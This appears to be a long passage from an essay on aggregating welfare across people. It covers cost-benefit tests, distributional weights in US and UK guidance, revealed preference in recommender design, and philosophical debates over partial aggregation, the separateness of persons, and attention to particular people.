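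Suppose a bridge already exists, an extra crossing costs nothing to provide, and three commuters would pay up to 5, 3 and 1 to cross. At a toll of 2, the first two commuters cross. Their surpluses are 3 and 1, and the bridge's owner collects 4, so the total benefit is 8. If the owner abolishes the toll, all three cross and their surpluses add up to 9. The 4 in tolls moves from the owner to the first two commuters, and the third commuter's crossing adds 1.

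By this measure the free bridge is better, even though its owner loses. The calculation avoids the limits of the Pareto standard by treating a unit of money as worth the same to everyone. But the third commuter may want to cross as much as the others and have less to spend.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks offered a justification for adding up money in this way. Kaldor counted a change as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Hicks counted it as an improvement if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up. Neither test requires anyone to actually pay. Kaldor thought economists could establish whether a policy produces enough for everyone to gain, and should leave politicians to decide whether the losers are compensated.

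Suppose one rich person would pay 100 for a project, and four poor people would each pay 15 to stop it. The project passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because 100 is more than the combined 60. If the rich person gave each of the others 20, all five would be better off. But the test doesn't require that payment, and without it the four poor people are worse off.

If an extra unit of money is worth three times as much to the poor people as to the rich one, their losses come to 180 in units of the rich person's money. The rich person's gain is only 100, so the project fails. It fails whenever an extra unit is worth more than about 1.67 times as much to the poor people. Leaving the figures unadjusted amounts to choosing a ratio of 1, so the test still compares one person's gain with another's loss.

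The example also uses a shortcut common in practice: it treats what people would pay to avoid a loss as the amount that would compensate them for it. The two amounts can differ because people can't pay more than they have. If each of the four poor people would pay only 15 to stop the project but would need 30 to accept it willingly, full compensation costs 120. The project then fails Kaldor's version, because the rich person gains only 100. It still passes Hicks's version, because the poor people can raise only 60 between them, which is too little to persuade the rich person to give up the project.

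In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found a more basic flaw, which is that a change and its later reversal can both pass Kaldor's test. Suppose Ann has two loaves and Bob has one cheese, and a policy would leave Ann with one loaf and Bob with two cheeses. Both would rather have a loaf and a cheese than two of either.

- **Adopting the policy.** Bob gains a cheese and Ann loses a loaf. Bob could give Ann a cheese, which would leave him where he started and give her a loaf and a cheese, which she prefers to two loaves.
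- **Reversing it.** Ann gains a loaf and Bob loses a cheese. Ann could give Bob a loaf, which would leave her with one, as under the policy, and give him a loaf and a cheese, which he prefers to two cheeses.

Whichever arrangement is in place, the other looks like an improvement. This happens because the policy changes which goods exist as well as who has them, and what the winners could offer depends on where they start. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. That rule does not rank Ann and Bob's two arrangements, and the economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1955 that it can approve every step in a longer series of changes that ends where it began.

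Defenders of the test don't usually claim that it is fair in each case. Hicks expected that if a government applied it to many policies over many years, most people would win more than they lost. This is plausible when gains and losses fall more or less at random, but much less so when the same people lose each time. Because the test measures gains and losses in money, people with little money are at a disadvantage every time it is applied.

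### Weighting dollars in official guidance

Governments can deal with this by multiplying each group's gains and losses by a distributional weight. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) presents the case for doing so. If analysts know how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer person, they can give more weight to dollars for people on low incomes and less to dollars for people on high incomes, so that each weighted dollar represents the same amount of welfare.

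The United States adopted such weights briefly. Its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to assess regulations in a document called Circular A-4. The 2003 version asked agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses, which they have rarely done in a meaningful way, according to Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines*. On 9 November 2023 OMB issued a new *Circular A-4* (2023) that let agencies weight a group's costs and benefits by

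weight = (the group's median income ÷ US median income)^−1.4

The 1.4 is an estimate that each 1% rise in income reduces the value of another dollar by about 1.4%. A group with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.64, and a group with twice the median gets about 0.38. If the four poor people and the rich person in the example had those incomes, the project would fail by 38 to 158. The ratio of 3 used above implies that the rich person earns only about 2.2 times as much as each of the others.

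Agencies did not have to use the weights. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the final text still required the ordinary figures. Agencies could present the weighted result as their main estimate, unless it was less informative about welfare. The Circular called the ordinary figures "traditionally weighted", which reflects the fact that counting every dollar equally is also a choice of weights.

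The new Circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), that directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. Febrizio and colleagues date the rescission to February 2025, while Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, dates it to January. The 2023 version of a companion document, Circular A-94, which covers federal programmes and spending, had used the same weights. OMB's director, Russell Vought, revoked that version on 8 April 2025 and reinstated the 1992 text in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025). The 1992 text's stated goal is "to promote efficient resource allocation", as quoted in Liscow and Sunstein's *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. The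 2003 and 1992 texts have been the federal guidance since then.

Britain has moved slightly the other way. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the guide British officials use to appraise spending, bases social value on welfare economics and counts distributional effects as part of that value. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes a stronger steer towards using distributional weights where relevant. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026*, a commentary with the same title, finds no major new guidance on how to do the analysis.

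Opponents of the American weights also had substantive objections. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) Social Welfare Function* objects that the formula assumes everyone has the same utility function, and that applying it to property losses could be very inefficient. Suppose a flood barrier can protect either $100,000 of property belonging to households on twice the median income or $20,000 belonging to households on half of it. The weighted values are about $38,000 and $53,000, so the government would protect the $20,000 and let the $100,000 be destroyed. The article also warns that people could be protected unequally against death, because richer people will pay more to reduce a risk to their lives. Unless the weights exactly cancel that difference, the same risk counts for more in one income group than in another.

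The economist Glenn Blomquist, who reviewed the draft for OMB, recommends in *Advice on Guidance* basing the main estimate on conventional market values and showing separately how groups of interest fare, so that decision-makers can weigh both. A single weighted number can hide whether a project scored well because it produced a lot or because it helped people whose gains were given more weight.

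Many economists add that taxes and benefits are a better tool for redistribution. A government could protect the more valuable property, tax its owners, and give poorer households more than the barrier would have saved them. But that defence only works if the government makes the transfer, and American cost-benefit rules can weigh against doing so. Leiserson explains in *Reforming regulation*, a proposal from October 2026, that formal analysis counts only the cost of administering and complying with transfers, because one party's gain cancels another's loss. In 2024, for example, the US Treasury announced measures against a form of tax avoidance by large partnerships and expected them to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse part of this, its analysis left out the lost revenue and found only one material effect, a $163 million saving in businesses'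 compliance costs. If officials leave fairness to the tax system and then assess tax rules this way, they don't consider fairness in either place.

### Why defer to choices?

None of these difficulties shows that officials should stop asking what people want. Weights change how much each person's choices count, but each person still decides what is worth having, and there are strong reasons to defer to them on that.

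One reason to add up what people choose is respect for them. Adults are entitled to run their own lives, including by spending money on things others consider a waste. An official who replaces a pensioner's bingo trips with better nutrition may improve her health, but also denies her the final say over her own life.

People's choices also reflect knowledge that nobody else has. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among individuals, who often couldn't put it into a report for a planner. A tenant may pay extra for a ground-floor flat because of a bad knee, or for a dull neighbourhood because her sister lives there. The rent she is willing to pay reflects these facts without her explaining them. It is also better evidence of what she wants than a survey answer, because she has to give up something else to pay it.

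Anyone who would overrule her needs to know her interests better than she does and have a reason to act on them. Officials have their own careers and prejudices, and companies have products to sell. A rule of counting what people choose restrains both, because they can't use the excuse that they know best.

These arguments are most convincing when people know what they are choosing, bear the consequences themselves and can learn from their mistakes. They are weaker for a patient picking a surgeon, and weaker still when whoever counts the choices also arranges the options.

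### Time spent as time wanted

A recommender's designers can make the same case for following what users do. Nobody at a video company knows that one user wants something quiet to watch beside a sleeping baby, but her clicks may reflect it. An editor who decided what was good for her would know less and might also be condescending.

Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms*, argue that technology companies have in effect adopted revealed preference theory from welfare economics. They write that YouTube optimises for viewing time, implicitly assuming that users want to spend the time they spend on videos and that what they want is best for them. They reject both assumptions, because someone scrolling through X may not consider scrolling part of a good life, may be acting on false beliefs, and has preferences that the platform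 worked to form. They also distrust satisfaction surveys, since a person who has adapted to low vision or poor internet access may report the same well-being as someone with neither problem. They would rather judge platforms by Sen's capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be.

Sgarro and Ramachandran interpret what companies do and offer no evidence that anyone at YouTube reasons this way. A business that sells advertising has a motive to maximise viewing time whatever its staff believe about welfare. But YouTube needs an argument like this to claim that its objective serves users, and the argument has problems even if one fully accepts revealed preference.

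Time spent on a service resembles what a user gives up more than what she gains. Suppose someone would spend up to 30 minutes finding a good recipe, and one search engine takes 5 minutes while another takes 20. By analogy with consumer surplus, the faster one leaves her 25 minutes better off and the slower one 10, yet she spends more time on the slower one. Maximising time spent is like judging the bridge by its toll revenue. Time spent on a film is different because watching is the point, but people use a feed both to search and to enjoy what they find, and the total doesn't separate the two.

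Users in an A/B test also never choose between the two feeds, so their minutes show only how they behaved on the one they got. Samuelson's shopper, by contrast, took basket A when basket B was also available. Given the choice, user A in the earlier example might well have picked Y.

### Several stakeholders, one planner

Some designers have broadened the objective beyond the user by building multistakeholder recommenders, which also take account of the people who supply the items, the platform and society at large, including people who never use the system. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, argue that researchers design and theorise these systems according to neoclassical welfare economics. This approach equates each party's welfare with the satisfaction of its preferences, infers those preferences largely from behaviour, and has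 the recommender trade them off as a social planner would.

Milano and colleagues think multistakeholder design improves on considering users alone because it makes existing trade-offs explicit. For example, online shops already boost less popular products to reduce the number that never sell. This is a hidden bias in a system that officially serves only the user, but a multistakeholder design can include it as a stated interest of the platform, which others can then dispute.

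Their example of Spotify shows how much can depend on the formula. In the system they describe, subscribers' fees go into a single pot, which the company divides among artists in proportion to streams. Suppose two subscribers each pay 10 and the company takes no share. One plays a star's songs 90 times, and the other plays a local band's songs 10 times. The star receives 18 and the band receives 2. If each subscriber's fee went only to the artists they played, both would receive 10. The pooled formula gives heavy listeners more influence, much as the Kaldor–Hicks test gives richer people more influence.

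A system that aims only to satisfy as many users as possible can still serve some of them badly. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a majority and a minority whose tastes the system measures with error. When errors are equally likely in both directions, recommendations are more concentrated and consumer welfare is more unequal than if the system knew everyone's tastes.

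Suppose 80 of 100 users want pop and 20 want jazz, and a system guesses each user's preference correctly 70% of the time. It will label 14 jazz fans correctly, but it will also label 24 pop fans as jazz fans, so most people with the jazz label want pop. Recommending pop to everyone satisfies 80 users, while following the labels satisfies only 70. A system that maximises the number of satisfied users will therefore recommend pop to everyone, and every jazz fan loses out, even though nobody decided that jazz fans matter less.

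### Do satisfied preferences justify a recommender?

Researchers commonly describe recommenders as estimating what users prefer and using the estimates to recommend good items. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) point out that this account assumes a theory of welfare, and they call the resulting justification "severely undertheorized and defective". In their view, the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers undermined long ago.

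People's choices, preferences and welfare can differ. A user may choose an item because it was at the top of the screen, without preferring it to the items further down. A preference can also have little to do with the welfare of the person who has it. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, you meet a stranger on a train and hope that her illness will be cured. If she recovers and you never hear of it, your preference is satisfied, but it is hard to see how your own life has gone better. A designer who wants to maximise welfare therefore needs to know which preferences contribute to it, and a log of clicks doesn't include that information.

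Recommenders pose a further difficulty because they can change what people want, more than shops can. Milano and colleagues note that if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, a system that shapes a user's preferences still serves that user by satisfying them, as long as the user genuinely holds them. Suppose a platform gradually turns someone who enjoys long documentaries into someone who wants short clips, which are cheaper to supply. On that theory, the platform served her well both before and after the change, and there is no reason to object to the change itself. The preferences may not even belong to one person. When a family shares a Netflix account, the system may attribute to the account a set of tastes that no member of the family has.

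Milano and colleagues reply on behalf of designers that some such influence is unavoidable. A platform with millions of items has to put something at the top, and any order will affect what people pick. Abolishing recommenders would leave users with more options than they could examine. They therefore recommend auditing how systems frame choices, monitoring which preferences the systems pick up, and explaining recommendations so that users can correct them. Their argument rules out a neutral feed, but it doesn't show that satisfying preferences is the right goal.

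A better reply is for designers to treat preferences as evidence of welfare and drop the claim that welfare consists in satisfying them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has defended this position for economics in general. A doctor can rely on a patient's reports of pain without believing that the reports are the illness, and a designer can follow users' choices because users usually know more about their own lives than the company does. This meets much of Khosrowi and Beck's challenge, since evidence can be useful before anyone has a complete theory of what it is evidence for. Khosrowi and Beck themselves think the foundations can be repaired, and they sketch a research programme for doing so.

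If choices count only as evidence, a company can't cite an increase in time spent as proof that users are better off. It has to ask whether users knew what they were getting, whether they had a real alternative, and whether the feed had trained them to want it. The evidence is weaker still because users tend to want one thing now and another on reflection.

It also gives designers a reason to look for more informative choices, such as direct choices between algorithms. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, ran an experiment on such choices and concludes that using them to curb abuse by platforms is not straightforward, though selling improved algorithms for a fee may be a viable business. Paying a fee would show that a user values the better algorithm more than something else the money could buy, which minutes can't show. But if a company added up what people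 would pay, the rich person's 100 would again outweigh the poor people's 60.

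## The case for limits on adding across people

A painful visit to the dentist is worthwhile because it saves the patient from worse pain later. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one person to a whole society, as if everyone's pains and pleasures belonged to a single life. Utilitarianism, he wrote, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick argued that, unlike the dental patient, a person whom others use for their own benefit "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice", just as Dana gets nothing back for losing her leg to spare strangers malaria.

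In Nozick's case of the utility monster, all the benefits go to a single being. Suppose nine ordinary people and one monster have ten loaves. An ordinary person gets 5 units of welfare from a first loaf, while the monster gets 6 from every loaf it eats. Giving the monster everything yields 60 units, compared with 51 from sharing equally, so a utilitarian lets the other nine starve.

The monster is outnumbered, so the number of people isn't the problem here. Comparing people one at a time would also favour the monster, because it gains 6 from a loaf that would give someone else 5. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off protects the nine, and a prioritarian can do that while still adding up totals. Dana's case is harder for prioritarians, because whatever finite weight they give her loss, a large enough crowd outweighs it.

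Utilitarians deny that they merge people. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, point out that many arguments for utilitarianism don't start from one person's choices. Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem, for example, keeps a separate ranking for each person. They also reject the demand for compensation, since it would let people veto any policy that made them worse off. Anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts some uncompensated losses.

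Critics also worry that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough antivenom for only one of two poison victims and is as indifferent about whom to save as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens. They agree with the critics that Connie is making a moral mistake, but say utilitarianism doesn't require her to make it. An art lover might let one painting burn to save five others and still regret losing the one that burned. In the same way, a utilitarian can care about each victim separately and feel torn.

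Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, examines several readings of Rawls's phrase and argues that none of them rules out aggregation. A rule can combine people's welfare and still take account of how they share it. For two people with welfare w₁ and w₂, one of Hirose's examples is

value = ½(w₁ + w₂) − ¼|w₁ − w₂|.

If two people each have 5, the value is 5. If one has 10 and the other has 0, the value is 2.5. The slogan about separate persons therefore needs an argument that explains which trade-offs between people are wrong.

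### Five lives against one

Taurek (1977) makes the most radical argument. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, he considers a doctor who can cure either one patient or five, and denies that the greater number is any reason to choose the five.

If David, the one patient, owns the drug, Taurek thinks he may keep it. If the five told him that their deaths would be worse than his, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, so nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as his. Taurek doesn't accept that an outcome can be worse without being worse for someone or for some purpose.

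Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to a friend of David's. The five have no more right to the friend's drug than to David's, so the friend may save David too. But if the five deaths were so much worse than David's that everyone had a duty to prevent them, liking David would be a feeble excuse for ignoring that duty. Taurek concludes that there is no such duty, setting aside special obligations such as a parent's or a doctor's. If all six were strangers to him, he would toss a coin to give each of them a 50% chance. He would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

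Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions Taurek's inference that if a person may favour himself, others may favour him too. Taurek applies this to a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Since the second stranger may keep the arm, he infers that a bystander may save it and let the first stranger die. Parfit asks whether any difference between the bystander and the second stranger could give only the bystander a duty to save the life. One candidate is that the bystander isn't going to lose an arm. If people may favour themselves because they would bear the loss, that permission doesn't extend to a bystander who bears none of it.

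Taurek's hardest case is a Coast Guard captain who can evacuate either a crowd at the north end of a volcanic island or a handful of people in the south. He grants that the captain may have a duty to go north, but he would base it on a policy that the ship's owners could all have accepted in advance. If 90 of 100 people will end up in the north and nobody knows in advance which ones, always going north gives each person a 90% chance of rescue, while a coin toss gives 50%.

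This resembles Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone, except that Taurek needs the islanders to be actually uncertain about where they will be. If ten of them already live in the south, the policy offers them nothing, and he thinks they could fairly refuse it. He therefore has no reason to save ninety people rather than ten whenever everyone knows in advance where they will be, a conclusion few other critics of aggregation accept.

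### The transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon wanted a theory that supports saving the greater number when the harms are equal, but also explains why small benefits to many people can't justify a grave harm to one. In his contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and individuals can object to a principle only on their own behalf. In his best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room. Sparing him an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting a football match that many people are enjoying. Each viewer can object only to missing part of the match, which is trivial compared with Jones's pain. Adding viewers doesn't produce a stronger objection, so the station should help Jones however many are watching.

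Parfit later proposed that we should help Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers. To separate this from Scanlon's explanation, he looked at cases where the small benefits go to people who are badly off. Chappell and Meissner describe a choice between giving one adult fifty more years of life and giving a million children with cancer five more years each. If we looked only at the largest individual benefit, we would help the adult, which seems clearly wrong. A prioritarian would help the children and, in the original case, Jones.

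That works for any realistic audience. But if Jones's pain counts for as much as the pleasure of a billion viewers, the pleasure of two billion outweighs it. Chappell and Meissner suggest that anyone still uneasy about this is misjudging scale, since people react in much the same way to a million and a billion despite the enormous difference. This is a good reason to distrust a snap judgement about a billion viewers. It has less force against Scanlon, who gives an argument that the number of viewers is irrelevant.

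### Which claims to add

Many philosophers now look for a rule between Taurek's and the utilitarian's, a position called partial or limited aggregation. They would let one person die to save enough others from paralysis, but never to prevent headaches, however many. Under Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, some gains and losses are too small to consider when others have much more at stake.

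*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) gives the most precise version. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain from it and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. A rescuer should discard the irrelevant claims, weight the rest by their strength, and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total.

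This leaves open how strong a claim must be to count against a stronger one. Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015) proposes a test based on how much people may favour themselves. Someone facing paraplegia may use their own medicine to prevent it even if a stranger will die without that medicine, so claims to be spared paraplegia are relevant when a life is at stake. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so claims to be spared headaches are irrelevant. Taurek also started from what people may do for themselves, but Voorhoeve uses it only to decide which claims a rescuer may add up.

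There is some evidence that people think this way. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. Asked what could take priority over saving a young adult's life, 63.9% said that enough cases of paraplegia could but no number of headaches could. Another 31.2% said neither could, and 4.1% said both could. He warns that the sample probably isn't typical even of philosophers.

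He also cites Oregon, where in 1990 officials setting priorities for Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people, ranked capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective. Daniel Hausman attributes the public outrage that followed to compassion for the dying, and notes that health systems everywhere treat minor ailments without much protest. Voorhoeve replies that these sometimes become serious, and that people may pay more towards a system that covers minor ailments.

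### Death, limbs and fingers

Partial aggregation can produce cyclic rankings when harms come in several sizes. Suppose five lost limbs outweigh one death and 1,000 lost fingers outweigh five lost limbs, but no number of lost fingers outweighs a death. A rescuer should then save the limbs rather than the life, the fingers rather than the limbs, and the life rather than the fingers.

Utilitarians break the circle by saving the fingers rather than the life. The philosopher Alastair Norcross extends this kind of chain down to headaches. If enough slightly smaller harms can outweigh a larger one at every step, and "worse than" carries over from step to step, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Larry Temkin, who defends partial aggregation, doubts that "better than" always carries over. Kamm and Voorhoeve need only a weaker claim, because their rules concern whom to save and don't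 have to rank outcomes.

The circle still affects what a rescuer does. Under Voorhoeve's rule, a rescuer who could save the life, the limbs or the fingers should save the limbs, because the claim against death makes the fingers irrelevant. If the life can't be saved, the rescuer should save the fingers. The rescuer therefore has to find out whether the dying person can be saved, despite having no intention of saving them.

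Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality also works like this. You may keep your spare room empty even though an asylum seeker needs it. If you have promised it to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker, whose need justifies breaking the promise. The example does show that an option nobody takes, in this case giving the room to the friend, can affect what else you may do. But Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve still hasn't solved the problems that come from cyclical choices.

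Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, found a different problem, which arises when people in the same group have different injuries. Suppose ten severe impairments outweigh a death and ten mild impairments outweigh a severe one, but mild impairments are irrelevant to death. A lifeboat can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment, and its crew heads for the 100. They then learn that someone in that group is also dying. If claims count only when they are relevant to the strongest claim in either group, the 100 mild impairments no longer count. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so learning that someone in the larger group is dying makes that group less worth saving, and the crew must turn around.

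Comparing each claim only with those on the other side avoids this, but it can also produce odd results. Suppose a rescuer must choose between one dying person and ten people facing severe impairment, and the ten only just outweigh the one. Then one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person's side, and a billion people facing mild impairment join the ten. The one added claim counts, because the worst harm on the other side is severe impairment, but the billion don't, because they compete with a death. The one added claim can tip the balance, so the rescuer saves two people and abandons a billion and ten.

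Tomlin was prepared to accept the view until he came up with these cases. Mann's *The relevance view* defends comparing claims only with claims on the other side, and Mann (2026) develops the defence at greater length.

Other philosophers changed the rule to avoid Tomlin's results, but Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) argues that every version faces a dilemma. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* sets out this dilemma with four harms: death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. Each is as bad as two of the next, and only claims within two steps of each other are relevant.

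| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbs or life | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Option 2 |
| Fingers or paraplegia | 100 paraplegias | 1,000 lost fingers | Option 2 |
| Both combined | 1 death and 100 paraplegias | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | Disputed |

Suppose the rescuer saves the limbs and fingers in the combined case. If the choice had been only between preventing the death and saving the fingers, the rescuer would have prevented the death. Adding 100 paraplegias to the dying person's side and five lost limbs to the other has therefore reversed the decision, even though the dying person's side gained more people with worse injuries. If the rescuer instead prevents the death and the paraplegias, then two groups that would not have been saved in separate choices are saved when the choices are combined.

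Hart accepts that groups can win together after losing separately, and shows that no partial aggregator can avoid this. He compares it to a football team that wins because its players combine well, though each is weaker than the opponent in the same position. He would match each claim with the closest relevant one on the other side. The paraplegias then cancel the lost limbs, nothing is left to outweigh the death, and the fingers remain irrelevant.

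Horton objects that if you made each choice by pressing one of a pair of buttons, what you should do would depend on whether your arms were long enough to reach both pairs at once. Hart replies that the choices should be treated as one only if making the first restricts the second, and arm length doesn't affect whether it does. This answers the button objection, but whether the dying person is saved still depends on whether the hospital makes one decision or two.

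A full aggregator avoids all of this. At Hart's rates a death equals eight lost fingers, so the combined options equal 408 and 1,010 lost fingers, and the limbs and fingers win in every row. But nine lost fingers would then outweigh a life. A higher rate would increase the number of fingers required, but some number would still outweigh a life.

### Repeated choices

Parfit also argued that refusing to add small benefits can leave everyone worse off. Suppose we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. A year is about half a million minutes. In a community of just over a million people, we face this choice once for each person, and each time we give that person the year. Everyone gains one year, but they would have gained about two years if we had given everyone else the minute each time.

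Chappell and Meissner add that giving out a minute is worth the same the first time as the millionth, so if choosing the minutes is better across the whole series, it is also better in a single choice. But a single choice costs one person a year without compensation, while over the whole series that person gets back twice what they lost. A critic who cares about what each individual loses therefore has reason to treat the two cases differently. Tomlin suggests that partial aggregators should apply their rule to the whole sequence, where nobody has a complaint about the minutes. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) answers a related argument of Horton's by rejecting its assumptions about how choices at different times must fit together.

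Norcross takes speed limits as a sign that we already let small conveniences outweigh deaths. A lower limit would save lives and slow many drivers down a little, yet most people don't think governments must keep lowering it. Critics can reply that drivers share the risk as well as the convenience, and that each may be better off accepting both. Whether this is a good reply depends on whether we compare drivers' claims before or after we know who will die.

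### Before or after the harm falls

Suppose a vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but gives each of them an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, so about 100 will die. Before the fact (ex ante), each child has a strong interest in the vaccine and faces only a tiny risk from it. After the fact (ex post), some children will have died so that others could avoid an illness. Anyone who judges after the fact and always satisfies the strongest claim must withhold the vaccine. According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon originally took the after-the-fact view.

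The vaccine is the better prospect for every child, so refusing it also means rejecting Harsanyi's Pareto condition for gambles. Critics of aggregation may welcome this, because the argument for utility legions depends on that condition.

Judging claims by people's risks before the outcome is known also has problems. In an example from *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024), a lottery will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save either those 800 or a Californian named Ted, who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker's risk is only one in ten thousand, which is too small to be relevant to Ted's certain death, so this approach means saving Ted and letting 800 people die. Johann Frick, who defends the approach, adds that we have reasons to make people better off apart from anyone's claim. Francis replies that those reasons need limits of their own,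 or headaches will again outweigh deaths. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that if people's only claims were against the small risk, it is hard to explain why the unlucky ones deserve compensation.

Francis also argues that judging after the fact fails to respect separate persons. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. We can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. Someone will almost certainly die, so judging after the fact favours stopping the lottery. But if Bill were the only entrant, it would be fine to prevent the broken fingers, since people impose similar risks on pedestrians whenever they drive. Bill's risk is the same when millions of others enter. Nobody faces a 99% risk of death, so no individual has a claim strong enough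 to make the fingers irrelevant. Michael Otsuka answers that whoever dies will be a real person with a real loss, even if we can't yet say who.

Francis concludes that a small risk of death can be weighed against another person's certain death. Suppose we can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers all die. Removing the risk saves 800 people on average, so Francis would protect the New Yorkers. The usual ways of judging before or after the fact both favour the Texans. The same disagreement affects how much people should spend on reducing unlikely catastrophes. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that scepticism about aggregation conflicts with giving priority to small chances of helping vast numbers of future people.

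Francis's reasoning also causes a problem in the lottery. If the broken fingers stay relevant, there are enough of them to outweigh the entrants' tiny risks, so we may prevent the broken fingers even though someone will then almost certainly die. Limits on aggregation were supposed to rule out trading a life for broken fingers. To rule it out here, defenders of those limits would have to give weight to a death that no particular person is likely to suffer.

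## The case for attending to particular people and relationships

Philosophers who argue about which claims a rescuer should add up usually stipulate that everyone in danger is a stranger to the rescuer. Others think this ignores most of moral life, which people spend among parents, children, friends, patients and neighbours. They think morality begins with seeing a particular person accurately and responding to that person, and that ranking outcomes by their totals comes later, if at all.

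### Seeing a person accurately

Weil thought that people who suffer need someone capable of attending to them, and that hardly anyone is. *Simone Weil on paying attention to others* reproduces a passage in which she warns that pity and a warm heart are not enough. She recalls a legend in which the Grail belongs to the first person to ask its guardian, a king three-quarters paralysed by a wound, what he is going through. Someone who merely pitied him might bring whatever invalids usually want. The Centre for Public Christianity quotes Weil as writing that to ask the question is to recognise that the sufferer exists "not only as a unit in a collection".

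She also didn't think people had to earn attention. The poet Joë Bousquet, who had been gravely injured in war, read some pages of hers closely. *La plus rare et la plus pure* translates her letter of thanks, in which she calls his attention a free gift and declines to conclude that the pages deserved it. Someone who ranks people's claims to help starts instead with whoever has the strongest claim.

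Murdoch used her story of the mother-in-law, M, to argue against philosophers of the 1950s who located morality in choices and outward acts. In the story, M learns to see her son's wife, D, more justly. Murdoch stipulates that D has since emigrated or died, so nothing M does can affect her. M makes no decision and changes no outcome when she looks again, yet Murdoch thought that she had been morally active.

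Such work matters for action too, because, as Murdoch wrote, "I can only choose within the world I can see". Suppose D were alive, widowed and short of money. While M sees D as a tiresome girl, she might wonder how much help decency requires. Once she sees D justly, she might want D to move in, which had not occurred to her before. Anyone who compares totals needs a list of options and a description of the people affected, and M's snobbery would have distorted both.

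M might be deceiving herself the second time she looks at D. Murdoch's test is whether M sees D undistorted by what M fears, expects or would like to be true, and a doting mother-in-law can fail it as badly as a snobbish one. But M can apply the test only by looking again, and the same biases could distort what she sees.

Utilitarians can accept much of this, since they need accurate perceptions to know how well off people are. They disagree with Murdoch about whether M's new view of D has any value when it makes no difference to anybody. A utilitarian can value M's effort as a habit that usually does good, but Murdoch thought it was worthwhile in itself.

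### One thought too many

The attention Weil described can go to any stranger, while the British philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring the people one loves. In a 1976 essay he discussed a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. Some moral theorists would let him save her because a general rule permits husbands to do so. Williams replied that a man who also needs to reflect that such rescues are permissible has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that his motive would simply be that she was his wife.

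A defender of impartial ethics can answer that nobody should consult a theory during an emergency. The man could work out beforehand that husbands who favor their wives make the world better, and then act from love in the emergency. Some readers think this meets the objection. Others, including the philosopher Susan Wolf, think the wife could still reasonably be disappointed if her husband's readiness to save her depended on how that earlier reasoning came out.

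Williams's more basic complaint is that it is unreasonable to expect someone to give up his deepest attachments and commitments whenever the impartial total favours something else. Williams thought these give people a reason to go on living at all, and that without them someone might not care about morality or anything else.

### Relationships as sources of reasons

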